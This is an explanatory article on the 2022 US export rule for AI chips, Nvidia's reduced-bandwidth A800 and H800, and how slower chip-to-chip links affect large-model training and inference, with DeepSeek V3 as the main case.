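# Export GPUs with Reduced Interconnect Bandwidth and DeepSeek's Training of V3 on the H800

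## Why training a large model depends on the links between chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that were both fast at computing and fast at exchanging data with other chips. The American company Nvidia responded by making versions of its A100 and H100 chips for the Chinese market, called the A800 and H800. These had the same AI computing speed as the originals but less bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass between chips each second. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s and published benchmark results in which V3 performed about as well as leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o (DeepSeek, 2024).

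DeepSeek's training of V3 on the H800 is the best-known test of whether a government can make a chip poor at training by limiting its links to other chips. The H800 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of processor companies use to train and run large AI models.

### Training and inference

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer transforms these lists and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token.

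Training searches for good values of the weights by repeating one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the GPUs run a batch of text through all the layers and compare the predicted tokens with the real ones. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse order and calculate how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. These results are called gradients. The weight update then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the next batch starts from the new weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens this way. Training also needs far more memory than storing the weights alone, because the backward pass uses activations from the forward pass and the optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, keeps running statistics for each weight.

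Inference, the running of a finished model, consists only of forward passes, and the weights stay fixed. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, explains that the GPU stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid repeating work. Each step then involves little arithmetic for the amount of data the GPU has to read, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model runs. Requests from different users are independent, so a company can serve more of them by running more copies of the model. A training run, by contrast, is a single calculation, and in the usual method every GPU has to arrive at the same updated weights before the next batch can begin.

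### Why the work needs many GPUs

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would fill 1,342 GB, or the memory of 17 H100s. Training also needs memory for gradients and activations.

Time is the larger obstacle. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021), a study from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft Research, estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, would take about 288 years on one V100, an Nvidia GPU two generations older than the H100, and 34 days on 1,024 A100s. The hardware is now old, but the ratio between these times still explains why developers of frontier models build clusters of thousands of GPUs.

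### Dividing a model among GPUs

The ways of splitting training across chips differ greatly in how much data they send and how often. Training is like office clerks working through a stack of papers (the text) according to a thick rule book (the model), which they correct as they go.

In data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and runs it on its own part of the batch. The GPUs then combine their gradients in an all-reduce, an operation that sums the values held by all GPUs and gives each of them the total. This moves a lot of data, one gradient for every weight, but only once per batch. Under good conditions, N GPUs come close to N times the speed of one, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). But the whole model has to fit on each GPU, and there cannot be more GPUs than text sequences in the batch. Enlarging the batch to use more GPUs eventually stops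 improving the training, according to Amer, Karim and colleagues (2026) in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models*, a review from Huawei Canada.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. One GPU holds, say, the first ten layers, the next GPU holds the following ten, and so on. For every microbatch (a slice of the batch), each stage sends activations to the next in the forward pass and gets back gradients of the same size in the backward pass. Traffic is light because it passes only between neighbouring stages. However, some GPUs sit idle, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work at the end of the batch. Narayanan and colleagues give this idle time, the "pipeline bubble", as (p − 1)/m of the ideal computing time for p stages and m microbatches. With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, it is about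 22%.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across GPUs. Each GPU computes only part of the result, so the GPUs have to add up their partial results before they can continue. This takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass, for every microbatch. By the formula of Narayanan and colleagues, a GPU that shares ten layers with seven others sends 70 times as much data as one microbatch's activations contain. A GPU in the middle of a pipeline sends only twice as much data as those activations contain, half of it forward and half back.

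According to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), tensor parallelism also needs fast links because its communication is hard to overlap with computation, so engineers mostly keep it inside a single server. Narayanan and colleagues reached the same rule by experiment: tensor parallelism within a server, pipeline parallelism across servers, and data parallelism to use any remaining GPUs. Their largest model, with a trillion parameters, ran on 3,072 A100s. Eight GPUs in each server split the work of each layer, 64 servers formed one pipeline, and six such pipelines worked on different text.

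### Mixture of experts and the all-to-all exchange

Expert parallelism, the fourth way to divide a model, applies only to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights. An MoE model replaces one large block of each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small function that scores the experts for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. The model can then grow in total size while the computing per token stays modest. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

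Because each token uses so few of the experts, it makes sense to place them on different GPUs. Each token's data then goes to the few GPUs that hold its experts, and the results come back. Amer and colleagues give an earlier DeepSeek model as an example. It has 64 routed experts, and on 16 GPUs each GPU holds four of them, along with a copy of the two experts that all tokens use.

In an MoE layer, every GPU sends each of the others the tokens whose experts are there, and after the experts process them, a second exchange returns the results. Each exchange is called an all-to-all. Unlike in an all-reduce, every message is distinct. Among 64 GPUs there are 4,032 sender-receiver pairs, each with its own data. For every microbatch, an MoE layer needs two all-to-alls in the forward pass, and DeepSeek's training schedule includes two more in the backward pass.

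The router decides where each token goes only when the token arrives, so engineers cannot fix the amount of traffic in advance. If the router sends too many tokens to the same expert, one GPU is overloaded while others stand idle. An expert also cannot begin until its tokens have arrived, as Amer and colleagues stress, whereas in data parallelism a GPU can start on the next piece of text while the gradient sums are still in transit. A group of 64 GPUs is too large for a normal server. With eight GPUs per server and tokens spread evenly, seven-eighths of the tokens' trips go to a different server.

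The same exchange happens when an MoE model answers users, since the tokens still have to reach their experts. The links between GPUs therefore matter for inference too, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that bandwidth sets the upper limit on how fast an MoE model can produce text.

### NVLink, InfiniBand and their units

A cluster uses one kind of link inside each server, or node, and another between nodes. In a standard H100 node, Nvidia's fast NVLink connects each of the eight GPUs to four switches, and Nvidia promises full speed between any two of the eight at the same time. Between nodes, data usually travel over InfiniBand, a network that GPUs reach through separate network cards, typically one per GPU. Some operators use Ethernet instead.

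Published speeds for these links follow two conventions that are easy to confuse. For the H100's NVLink, NVIDIA (2022) quotes 900 GB/s of "total" bandwidth, which adds up the traffic in both directions. *ML Engineering* breaks this down into 18 links, each carrying 25 GB/s one way, for 450 GB/s per direction. Makers of network equipment quote one direction, and they use gigabits (Gb) where chip makers use gigabytes (GB). A byte is eight bits, so a 400 Gbps InfiniBand card carries 50 GB/s each way.

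| Link in the H100 generation | What it connects | Speed as usually quoted | Speed in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | GPUs in the same node | 900 GB/s, both directions added | 450 GB/s |
| PCIe Gen 5 | A GPU and the rest of its server | 128 GB/s, both directions added | 64 GB/s |
| InfiniBand, one card | GPUs in different nodes | 400 Gbps, one direction | 50 GB/s |

A GPU that sends data to another uses one direction of the link, so the last column gives the fair comparison. In that column, the H100's NVLink is nine times as fast as its InfiniBand. Both are much slower than the GPU's own memory, which SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists at 3,350 GB/s.

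Link speeds quoted with the same number can differ, because some are in bytes and others in bits, and some count both directions while others count one. The H800's NVLink runs at 400 GB/s bidirectionally and a common InfiniBand card at 400 Gbps, but in one direction NVLink carries 200 GB/s and the card carries 50 GB/s. Zhao and colleagues use 900 GB/s both for the H100's NVLink, where it is the sum of both directions, and for Nvidia's later GB200 system, where it is the speed in one direction.

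### When a chip waits for data

Adding GPUs shortens a training run only while each GPU has enough to compute between data exchanges. Narayanan and colleagues compared their own combination of methods with ZeRO-3, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest from other GPUs as needed. For a model the size of GPT-3, ZeRO-3 needed an estimated 74 days on 768 A100s and the same on 1,536, because each GPU worked at half the speed on the larger cluster. The same doubling cut the combined method's estimated time from 43 days to 23. The researchers attribute the difference to their method sending less data between nodes, though part of it probably comes from the smaller microbatches that ZeRO-3 had to use on the larger cluster, which also make each GPU less efficient.

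Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, a guide to Google's own AI chips, calls a model "communication bound" when its communication takes longer than its computation. The more arithmetic a chip can do in the time it takes to send one number, the sooner a model reaches that point. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it could do about 40,000 operations in the time one such number takes to cross an InfiniBand card at full speed, and about 4,400 in the time it takes to cross NVLink. The true figures are lower because real runs stay well below the peak, but if a program does fewer operations than that for each number it sends, communication takes longer than computation.

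How much a slower link delays training depends largely on whether the chip can compute while data are in transit. If a training step involves 10 milliseconds of computing and 4 of communication, and the two overlap perfectly, the step takes 10 milliseconds. Halving the link's speed doesn't lengthen the step, because the communication then takes 8 milliseconds, which is still less than the computing. If the communication originally takes 6 milliseconds, the slower link needs 12, and the chip waits 2 milliseconds in every step. Without any overlap, the chip waits for all of the communication at any link speed.

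## How the 2022 export rule led to the A800 and H800

### The letters of August 2022

The US government first restricted Nvidia's A100 and forthcoming H100 by letter, six weeks before it published a rule. On 26 August 2022 it told the company that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export either chip to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. The requirement also covered systems containing the chips, such as Nvidia's DGX servers. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes these terms from Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*, the government's concern was that the Chinese military might use the chips or obtain them through other buyers.

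Export lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can send one to a company when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a foreign military. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) noted that BIS rarely sends them. AMD, the other large American maker of AI GPUs, reported a similar requirement for its MI250 and MI250X. In a question to BIS that October, someone pointed out that manufacturers that build such chips into servers had received no letters. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) replied for BIS that she could not comment on specific letters and that the new rule now applied to everyone.

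The August requirement took the same form as the later rule. It covered the A100, the H100 and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip bandwidth, as Converge Digest reported at the time. Nvidia therefore knew in August that it could still sell, without a licence, a chip that fell clearly below the A100 on either measure.

Nvidia also had good reason to make an alternative chip. It estimated that the requirement put about $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter, and mainland China had brought in 26% of its revenue in the 2022 financial year (TechNode, 2022). By late September, the Chinese outlet Caixin was reporting that Nvidia planned to offer its Chinese customers alternatives that would meet most of their needs (TechNode, 2022). Nvidia later said that the first of these, the A800, "went into production in Q3". If that means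 the calendar quarter, production began before the October rule. Nvidia's own third quarter ran to the end of October, so production may have begun after the rule, but the Caixin report suggests that work was under way before it.

### The test in classification 3A090

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) on 7 October. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect without waiting for public comments, and its chip provisions applied from 21 October. The rule restricted chipmaking equipment and items for Chinese supercomputers, and it created a new classification for AI chips, 3A090. Exporters needed a licence to send chips in this class to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse unless there was a strong reason to approve. The rule also covered chips that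 companies make abroad with American technology or software, which mattered because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

A chip fell under 3A090 if it met two conditions. The first was an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more over all its inputs and outputs, to or from chips other than volatile memory. This rate adds up both directions, as Nvidia's own NVLink figures do, and counts NVLink together with PCIe, the connection to the rest of the server. It excludes traffic between a GPU and its own memory chips, which is so fast (3,350 GB/s on the H100) that counting it would put a powerful GPU over 600 GB/s even with no link to any other GPU.

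The second condition was a processing performance of 4,800 or more. To get this number, one multiplies the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reaches 4,800 (300 × 16), and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8). GPUs typically work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the results are similar whichever format a manufacturer advertises. If they differ, the highest one counts. This measure later became known as total processing performance, or TPP.

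Under the rule's technical notes, BIS took both figures from the highest values the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so nobody had to test the chip. For computing speed, it used the rate for dense matrices. Nvidia often advertises a rate twice as high that assumes "sparsity", where many of the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them, so one has to halve those figures before applying the rule.

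The control applied only to chips that met both conditions. Nvidia could therefore sell a chip with fast links if its computing speed was modest, or a chip with any computing speed if its total bandwidth stayed below 600 GB/s.

### What officials said the bandwidth condition was for

Kendler, then the Commerce Department's Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, explained the test in a public briefing. She said the restrictions applied only to chips that exceeded a very high computing threshold and "are also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". She presented this as part of BIS's effort to limit the rule to the items of greatest concern for national security and affect commerce as little as possible. She said BIS had designed the rule to catch only the most advanced chips and supercomputers then in existence.

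In the rule's preamble, BIS said the advanced computing controls as a whole were meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, or to develop AI and supercomputers, for military modernisation, nuclear weapons design, intelligence and surveillance. Large AI models and supercomputers both need many chips working together, which is presumably why BIS considered bandwidth. But it did not base the test on any particular kind of AI work. Asked which parameters of AI BIS had considered, Kendler answered that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI. Press coverage made the link to training clearer. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China's export ban* (2023), a Reuters story, explained that slower transfer rates mean longer training times.

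The narrow test fitted poorly with the larger aim Kendler described in the same briefing. She recalled National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's view that the United States should no longer be content with a relative advantage in advanced chips and should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". A test with two conditions is easier to avoid than a test with one, because a manufacturer only has to change whichever feature costs less to change. BIS also seems to have had some doubt about the scope, since it asked for public comment on whether these chips needed a broader or different control.

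### Four chips against the test

Nvidia sells these GPUs as plug-in cards and as modules for server boards. The table gives figures for the modules, which DeepSeek used. The A800 and H800 figures come from Lenovo's product guides, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* and *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*, and the H100 figures come from a specification sheet by the server vendor Source Code.

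| Chip | Processing performance (threshold 4,800) | NVLink, GB/s | PCIe, GB/s | Total bandwidth, GB/s (threshold 600) | In class 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 64 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 64 | 464 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 128 | 528 | No |

The A800 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The A100 has the same processing performance, since according to Lenovo the two chips differ only in NVLink speed. That is 4% above the processing threshold, and the A100's NVLink speed of 600 GB/s is exactly the bandwidth threshold. BIS evidently set both thresholds to cover the A100, as it had in the August letter.

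Source Code lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is half that, about 989 trillion, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives about 15,800, or 3.3 times the threshold. According to Lenovo's guide, the H800 differs from the H100 only in NVLink speed and 64-bit performance, so it reaches the same number. The plug-in version of the H800 is slower, but its figure of about 12,100 is still about 2.5 times the threshold.

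The H800 therefore fell outside the control only because of its bandwidth. Its NVLink provides 400 GB/s and its PCIe connection 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s, which is 72 GB/s below the 600 GB/s limit. Each NVLink link carries 50 GB/s in both directions together, so 400 GB/s is the equivalent of eight links. Nvidia could have added a ninth and stayed under the limit, at 578 GB/s. Leaving PCIe out of the sum would not change the outcome for any of the four chips, because the A100 reaches 600 GB/s with NVLink alone.

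The rule stopped sales of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, but allowed sales of the H800, which has more than three times the A100's processing performance and two-thirds of its NVLink bandwidth. For any work in which the GPUs exchange little data, a Chinese customer was better off with the H800.

Sellers still needed a licence for chips outside 3A090 if they knew the chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer, or if the buyer was on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations that it considers a security risk. The rule also created a lower class, 3A991.p, for chips that either do at least 8 trillion operations per second or move at least 150 GB/s. BIS controlled this class only for anti-terrorism reasons, which matter for exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

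### What Nvidia cut and what it left alone

In the A800, Nvidia reduced NVLink bandwidth by a third, from 600 to 400 GB/s, and changed nothing else. In the H800, it reduced NVLink bandwidth by 56%, from 900 to 400 GB/s, and also removed nearly all of the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic. Scientists use 64-bit numbers for simulations that need high precision, such as models of weather or nuclear explosions, while AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The H100 module does up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and Lenovo lists 0.8 trillion for the plug-in version of the H800. The difference between module and plug-in versions explains only a small part of this eighty-fold drop.

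Zhao and colleagues attribute both cuts to regulatory compliance, but the test in 3A090 did not require the cut in 64-bit speed. Even at 67 trillion operations per second, the H100's 64-bit processing performance is 67 × 64 = 4,288, which is below the threshold. The H800's computing speed also no longer mattered for this test once its bandwidth was under 600 GB/s.

The supercomputer provision of the same rule may explain the H800's low 64-bit speed. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. A cluster of H800s would need some 125,000 GPUs to do so, and would reach the 32-bit threshold first, at about 3,000 GPUs using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek trained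 V3 on 2,048 H800s, which is below that number but above the 1,500 H100s that would reach the 64-bit threshold. This explanation is based only on arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues do not say which regulation they mean.

Nvidia changed almost nothing else that matters for AI. The H800 is as fast as the H100 on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and Lenovo's guide mentions no change to its memory. The network between servers was also unaffected. InfiniBand cards reach the GPU through PCIe, and the test counted PCIe's full 128 GB/s whether or not a network card was attached, so customers could use the fastest cards on the market without bringing the GPU closer to the 600 GB/s limit. In DeepSeek's servers each H800 had a 400 Gbps InfiniBand card, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a way to make up for the slower NVLink.

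### Whether a buyer could undo the limit

The bandwidth condition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 GB/s. Limiting a chip's speed only in software would not have been enough, because a chip that a customer could restore to full speed would still have needed a licence.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 complied with the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The company also told AI Business that the hardware "ensures" the chip always meets the test, according to *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. Both claims come from Nvidia, which had a large interest in the outcome. Lee (2022) reports in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800, and that the department also declined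 to comment.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the limit held, at least on the H800. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek's engineers could use about 160 GB/s of the 200 GB/s that the chip's NVLink offers in each direction, and they wrote their training software around this limit. If they could have lifted it by reprogramming the chip, they would have had good reason to do so, but also reason not to publish that they had.

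### Launch and buyers

Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November 2022, a month after the rule appeared and only after Reuters noticed Chinese sellers advertising the chip. Two large Chinese server makers, Inspur and H3C, were already offering machines with it, and the A800 had replaced the A100 in promotional material for one of these products. The distributor OmniSky had posted the specifications. Lee also quoted Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, who called the A800 a repackaged A100 and considered the slower links a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

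The H800 followed in March 2023. Nvidia said the cloud computing units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia Tweaks Another Flagship AI Chip for Export to China*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said young Chinese companies building language models could look forward to using Nvidia's technology through these firms' clouds.

This time Nvidia declined to say what it had changed. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that the H800's chip-to-chip rate was about half that of the H100. Data Center Dynamics and Tom's Hardware both reported this as about 300 GB/s, apparently by halving the A100's 600 GB/s. Half of the H100's 900 GB/s would be 450 GB/s. The correct figure for the H800 is 400 GB/s, according to both Lenovo and Zhao and colleagues. Tom's Hardware was still right that Nvidia had cut the H100's speed by more than the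 one-third it cut from the A100's.

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many A800s and H800s Nvidia sold. The available dollar figures show that the business was large, but none covers these two chips alone. In August 2022, before the A800 went on sale, Nvidia estimated that the new licence requirement might affect $400 million of one quarter's sales to China. When Data Center Dynamics wrote about the H800 in March 2023, it was unclear how much of that loss the modified chips had made good. In October 2023 a new rule ended sales of both chips, about a year after the A800 appeared and seven months after the H800. The rule put about $5 billion of Chinese orders for advanced chips at risk, according to Fortune (2023), citing *The Wall Street Journal*. That figure may include other products, such as the L40S, another Nvidia GPU under the same restrictions.

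## What the slower link costs in training and in inference

### Transfer time and step time

The time a transfer takes is roughly the amount of data divided by the speed of the link:

communication time = bytes sent ÷ bandwidth

One gigabyte takes 5 milliseconds (ms) to cross the H800's NVLink, at 200 GB/s in one direction, and 2.2 ms to cross the H100's, at 450 GB/s. These times leave out latency, the fixed delay before the first byte arrives. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) call this delay small for the message sizes typical in training, in the Nvidia paper *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*.

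The length of a step, with and without overlap, is:

step time without overlap = computing time + communication time

step time with perfect overlap = the larger of the two

Real training runs fall between these limits. Engineers call communication "exposed" when the GPU has nothing to compute while it waits for data, and only exposed communication lengthens a training step.

The H800 takes 2.25 times as long as the H100 to send the same data over NVLink. When computing has to wait for these transfers, the H800's step is longer by 1.25 times the share of the H100's step spent waiting. A share of 8% makes the H800's step 10% longer, and a share of 20% makes it 25% longer. If the transfers overlap perfectly with computing, the H800 is no slower as long as the H100's NVLink traffic takes less than 44% as long as its computing.

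Tensor parallelism uses NVLink the most, and its communication is hard to overlap with computation because each all-reduce needs the result of the matrix multiplication before it, and the next multiplication needs the result of the all-reduce. According to Fan and colleagues, a GPU can overlap the two only by splitting the multiplication into smaller pieces, which it processes less efficiently. Overlap also takes up computing capacity on Nvidia's chips because the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of the GPU that do the computing, also have to work on communication, as *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) points out.

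### A dense model on eight GPUs

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because it is a large dense model with a published design. It has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, meaning it represents each token as 16,384 numbers. Suppose a company trains such a model with tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs of each node. The model is too large to train on one node, so several nodes would form a pipeline, but the ratio of computation to NVLink traffic is the same in every layer. The totals below cover all 126 layers.

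Training takes about 2,448 billion operations per token, or 306 billion for each of the eight GPUs that share a layer. If a GPU sustains 500 trillion operations per second, about half its peak on 16-bit numbers, it needs 612 ms to do its share of the work for 1,000 tokens.

Each layer needs four all-reduces. In the usual method, a GPU sends seven-eighths of the data to add up the partial results and the same amount again to share the total, or 1.75 times the size of the activations. At two bytes per number, the activations take 32,768 bytes per token, so each GPU sends 4 × 1.75 × 32,768 bytes, or about 229 KB, per token and layer. Over 126 layers and 1,000 tokens, this comes to 28.9 GB.

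| Time per 1,000 tokens | H100 (450 GB/s) | H800 (200 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 612 ms | 612 ms |
| NVLink traffic | 64 ms | 145 ms |
| Total without overlap | 676 ms | 757 ms |
| Total with perfect overlap | 612 ms | 612 ms |

Without overlap, the H800 takes an estimated 12% longer, so it does about 11% less work per hour. The number of tokens doesn't change these percentages, since computing and traffic both grow in proportion to it.

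The result is most sensitive to the assumed computing speed. At 400 trillion operations per second the H800 is 10% slower, and at the full peak of 989 trillion, which no real run reaches, it is 21% slower. If both chips get only 80% of their nominal NVLink speed, as DeepSeek's engineers did on the H800, the penalty is 14%. It is also 14% if the GPUs save memory by storing only part of the activations between operations, which adds a quarter to the traffic according to Fan and colleagues' formula. With both changes it is 18%. The traffic between nodes is the same on both chips, and any time the GPUs spend waiting for it would make the percentage slightly smaller.

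Measurements on H100 servers suggest that the estimate is reasonable but perhaps low for smaller models. *Domino* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, trained several models with tensor parallelism on one to four H100 nodes. Communication took 17% to 43% of the time for a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, and 22% to 47% across a range of GPT-3 and Llama 2 models. If the 17% comes from the single-node run, which seems likely because the share grew with the number of nodes, an H800 would have been about 21% slower. That is probably too high, since measured communication time includes delays unrelated to bandwidth. The larger shares can't be used to estimate the H800's slowdown, because part of that traffic crossed InfiniBand, which is equally fast on both chips.

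Wang and colleagues also tried cutting each batch into slices, so that a GPU computes on one slice while the all-reduce for another is in transit. On the H100, this made training up to 1.3 times as fast as with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, so it recovered a good part of the exposed time. The method should help more on an H800, which has more exposed time to recover.

### Why wider models lose less

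Doubling a model's width quadruples the computing needed per token in each dense layer, because the layer's matrices grow with the square of the width. The traffic between GPUs only doubles, because they exchange just the activations, whose size is proportional to the width.

A typical dense layer of width h has about 12h² weights, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Each of eight GPUs therefore does 9h² operations per token and sends 14h bytes. For a GPU that does F operations per second over a link of B bytes per second, this gives:

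communication time ÷ computing time = 14F ÷ (9hB)

The width is in the denominator, so the ratio halves when the width doubles. The table uses the same assumptions as before, including 500 trillion operations per second and no overlap.

| Width | A model of this width | NVLink's share of the H100's time | Extra time on the H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | GPT-3 13B | 25% | 32% |
| 8,192 | Llama 3 70B | 17% | 22% |
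| 12,288 | GPT-3 175B | 12% | 15% |
| 16,384 | Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 12% |
| 32,768 | (hypothetical) | 5% | 6% |

The 25% for GPT-3 13B falls within the 17% to 43% range that Wang and colleagues measured for that model. The smallest model in the table loses the most, which is odd because the rule was aimed at the most advanced AI. However, a 13-billion-parameter model is also much easier to train without tensor parallelism, so its developer can avoid most of the loss.

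Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024) applied the argument about width to an extreme case in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*. They planned the training of a hypothetical dense model with 100 trillion parameters and a width of 244,224 on Nvidia's GB200 racks, in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs. In the forward pass, each layer would spend 133 ms on computing and 8.2 ms on tensor-parallel traffic, and they estimated that exposed communication of all kinds would take only 5% of a training step. They assumed an NVLink speed of 1.8 TB/s, which counts both directions. With the 900 GB/s that Zhao and colleagues give for one direction, the share would be about 8.5%, which is still small.

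The same researchers estimated 20% for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with the same number of parameters. The MoE model does only a third as much computing per token, so there is less computation to overlap with communication, and exchanging gradients between racks takes longer than the backward pass it overlaps with. Slower links therefore affect an MoE model more than a dense model of the same total size.

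The penalty also depends on how many GPUs share a layer. If four H800s share each layer of the 405-billion-parameter model instead of eight, each GPU does twice as much computing but sends slightly less data, and the penalty falls from 12% to 5%.

Developers can adjust this number to the hardware. Fan and colleagues give a formula for the best number of GPUs in a scheme where each GPU stores only a slice of its weights and collects the rest before each use:

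best number = √(1.2 × (h′/s) × (B₁/B₂))

h′ is the width of the large matrices in the middle of a layer, s is the number of tokens each GPU handles, B₁ is the bandwidth between the GPUs that share a layer, and B₂ is the bandwidth over which GPUs exchange weights and gradients. Splitting a layer across more GPUs increases activation traffic but reduces weight traffic, and the formula gives the number of GPUs that best balances the two. If the weights travel over InfiniBand, moving from the H100 to the H800 reduces only B₁, by a factor of 2.25. The best number of GPUs then falls by a third (√2.25 = 1.5), for example from six to four. The 12% estimate assumes that a Chinese developer would copy a method designed for the H100, so it overstates the loss for a developer who adapts. DeepSeek went further and trained V3 without any tensor parallelism.

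### DeepSeek's speed limit for inference

The best-known calculation of what links cost in inference comes from DeepSeek's engineers, and people can easily misread it as a comparison of the H800 with the H100. Zhao and colleagues asked how fast an MoE model like V3 could produce text for one user if communication were the only limit. They assumed that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, eight that the router picks and one that all tokens use. A token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way to the experts and two bytes each on the way back. For each layer, a GPU therefore sends:

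(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers = 6.05 MB

The two exchanges together take 120.96 microseconds (µs) at the 50 GB/s of one InfiniBand card. DeepSeek alternates two batches, so that one computes while the other communicates. This keeps the GPU busy, but each batch has to wait for the other's turn, which doubles the time per layer to 241.92 µs. V3 has 61 layers, so each new token takes at least 14.76 ms, which limits the speed to 67 tokens per second.

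Zhao and colleagues then repeated the calculation for Nvidia's GB200 rack, whose NVLink carries 900 GB/s in one direction. The two exchanges take 6.72 µs, and the ceiling rises to about 1,200 tokens per second, which they describe as purely theoretical.

This compares a network that connects separate nodes with a link that connects 72 GPUs in one rack. The 50 GB/s is the same for H100s and H800s with the same network cards. The middle rows of the table show the formula's results for the two chips' NVLink.

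| Link | Speed in one direction | Two exchanges | Time per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand, one card | 50 GB/s | 120.96 µs | 14.76 ms | 67 |
| H800's NVLink | 200 GB/s | 30.24 µs | 3.69 ms | 271 |
| H100's NVLink | 450 GB/s | 13.44 µs | 1.64 ms | 610 |
| GB200's NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.72 µs | 0.82 ms | about 1,200 |

The H100's theoretical ceiling is 2.25 times the H800's, but V3 can reach neither, because both ceilings assume that NVLink connects all the GPUs that hold experts. In these chips' servers, NVLink connects only eight GPUs. V3's weights take up 671 GB at one byte each, and eight GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total, so the experts must be spread across more than one node.

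Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper from Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, that DeepSeek spread the experts over 144 H800s in 18 nodes to generate text for users. If the tokens spread evenly, 94% of their transfers go to a different node. Zhao and colleagues add that DeepSeek's online service sends the entire exchange through the network cards, because transfers over NVLink would occupy SMs that could be computing. The speed of the H800's NVLink therefore doesn't affect the exchange between experts, and a cluster of H100s would have the same ceiling of 67.

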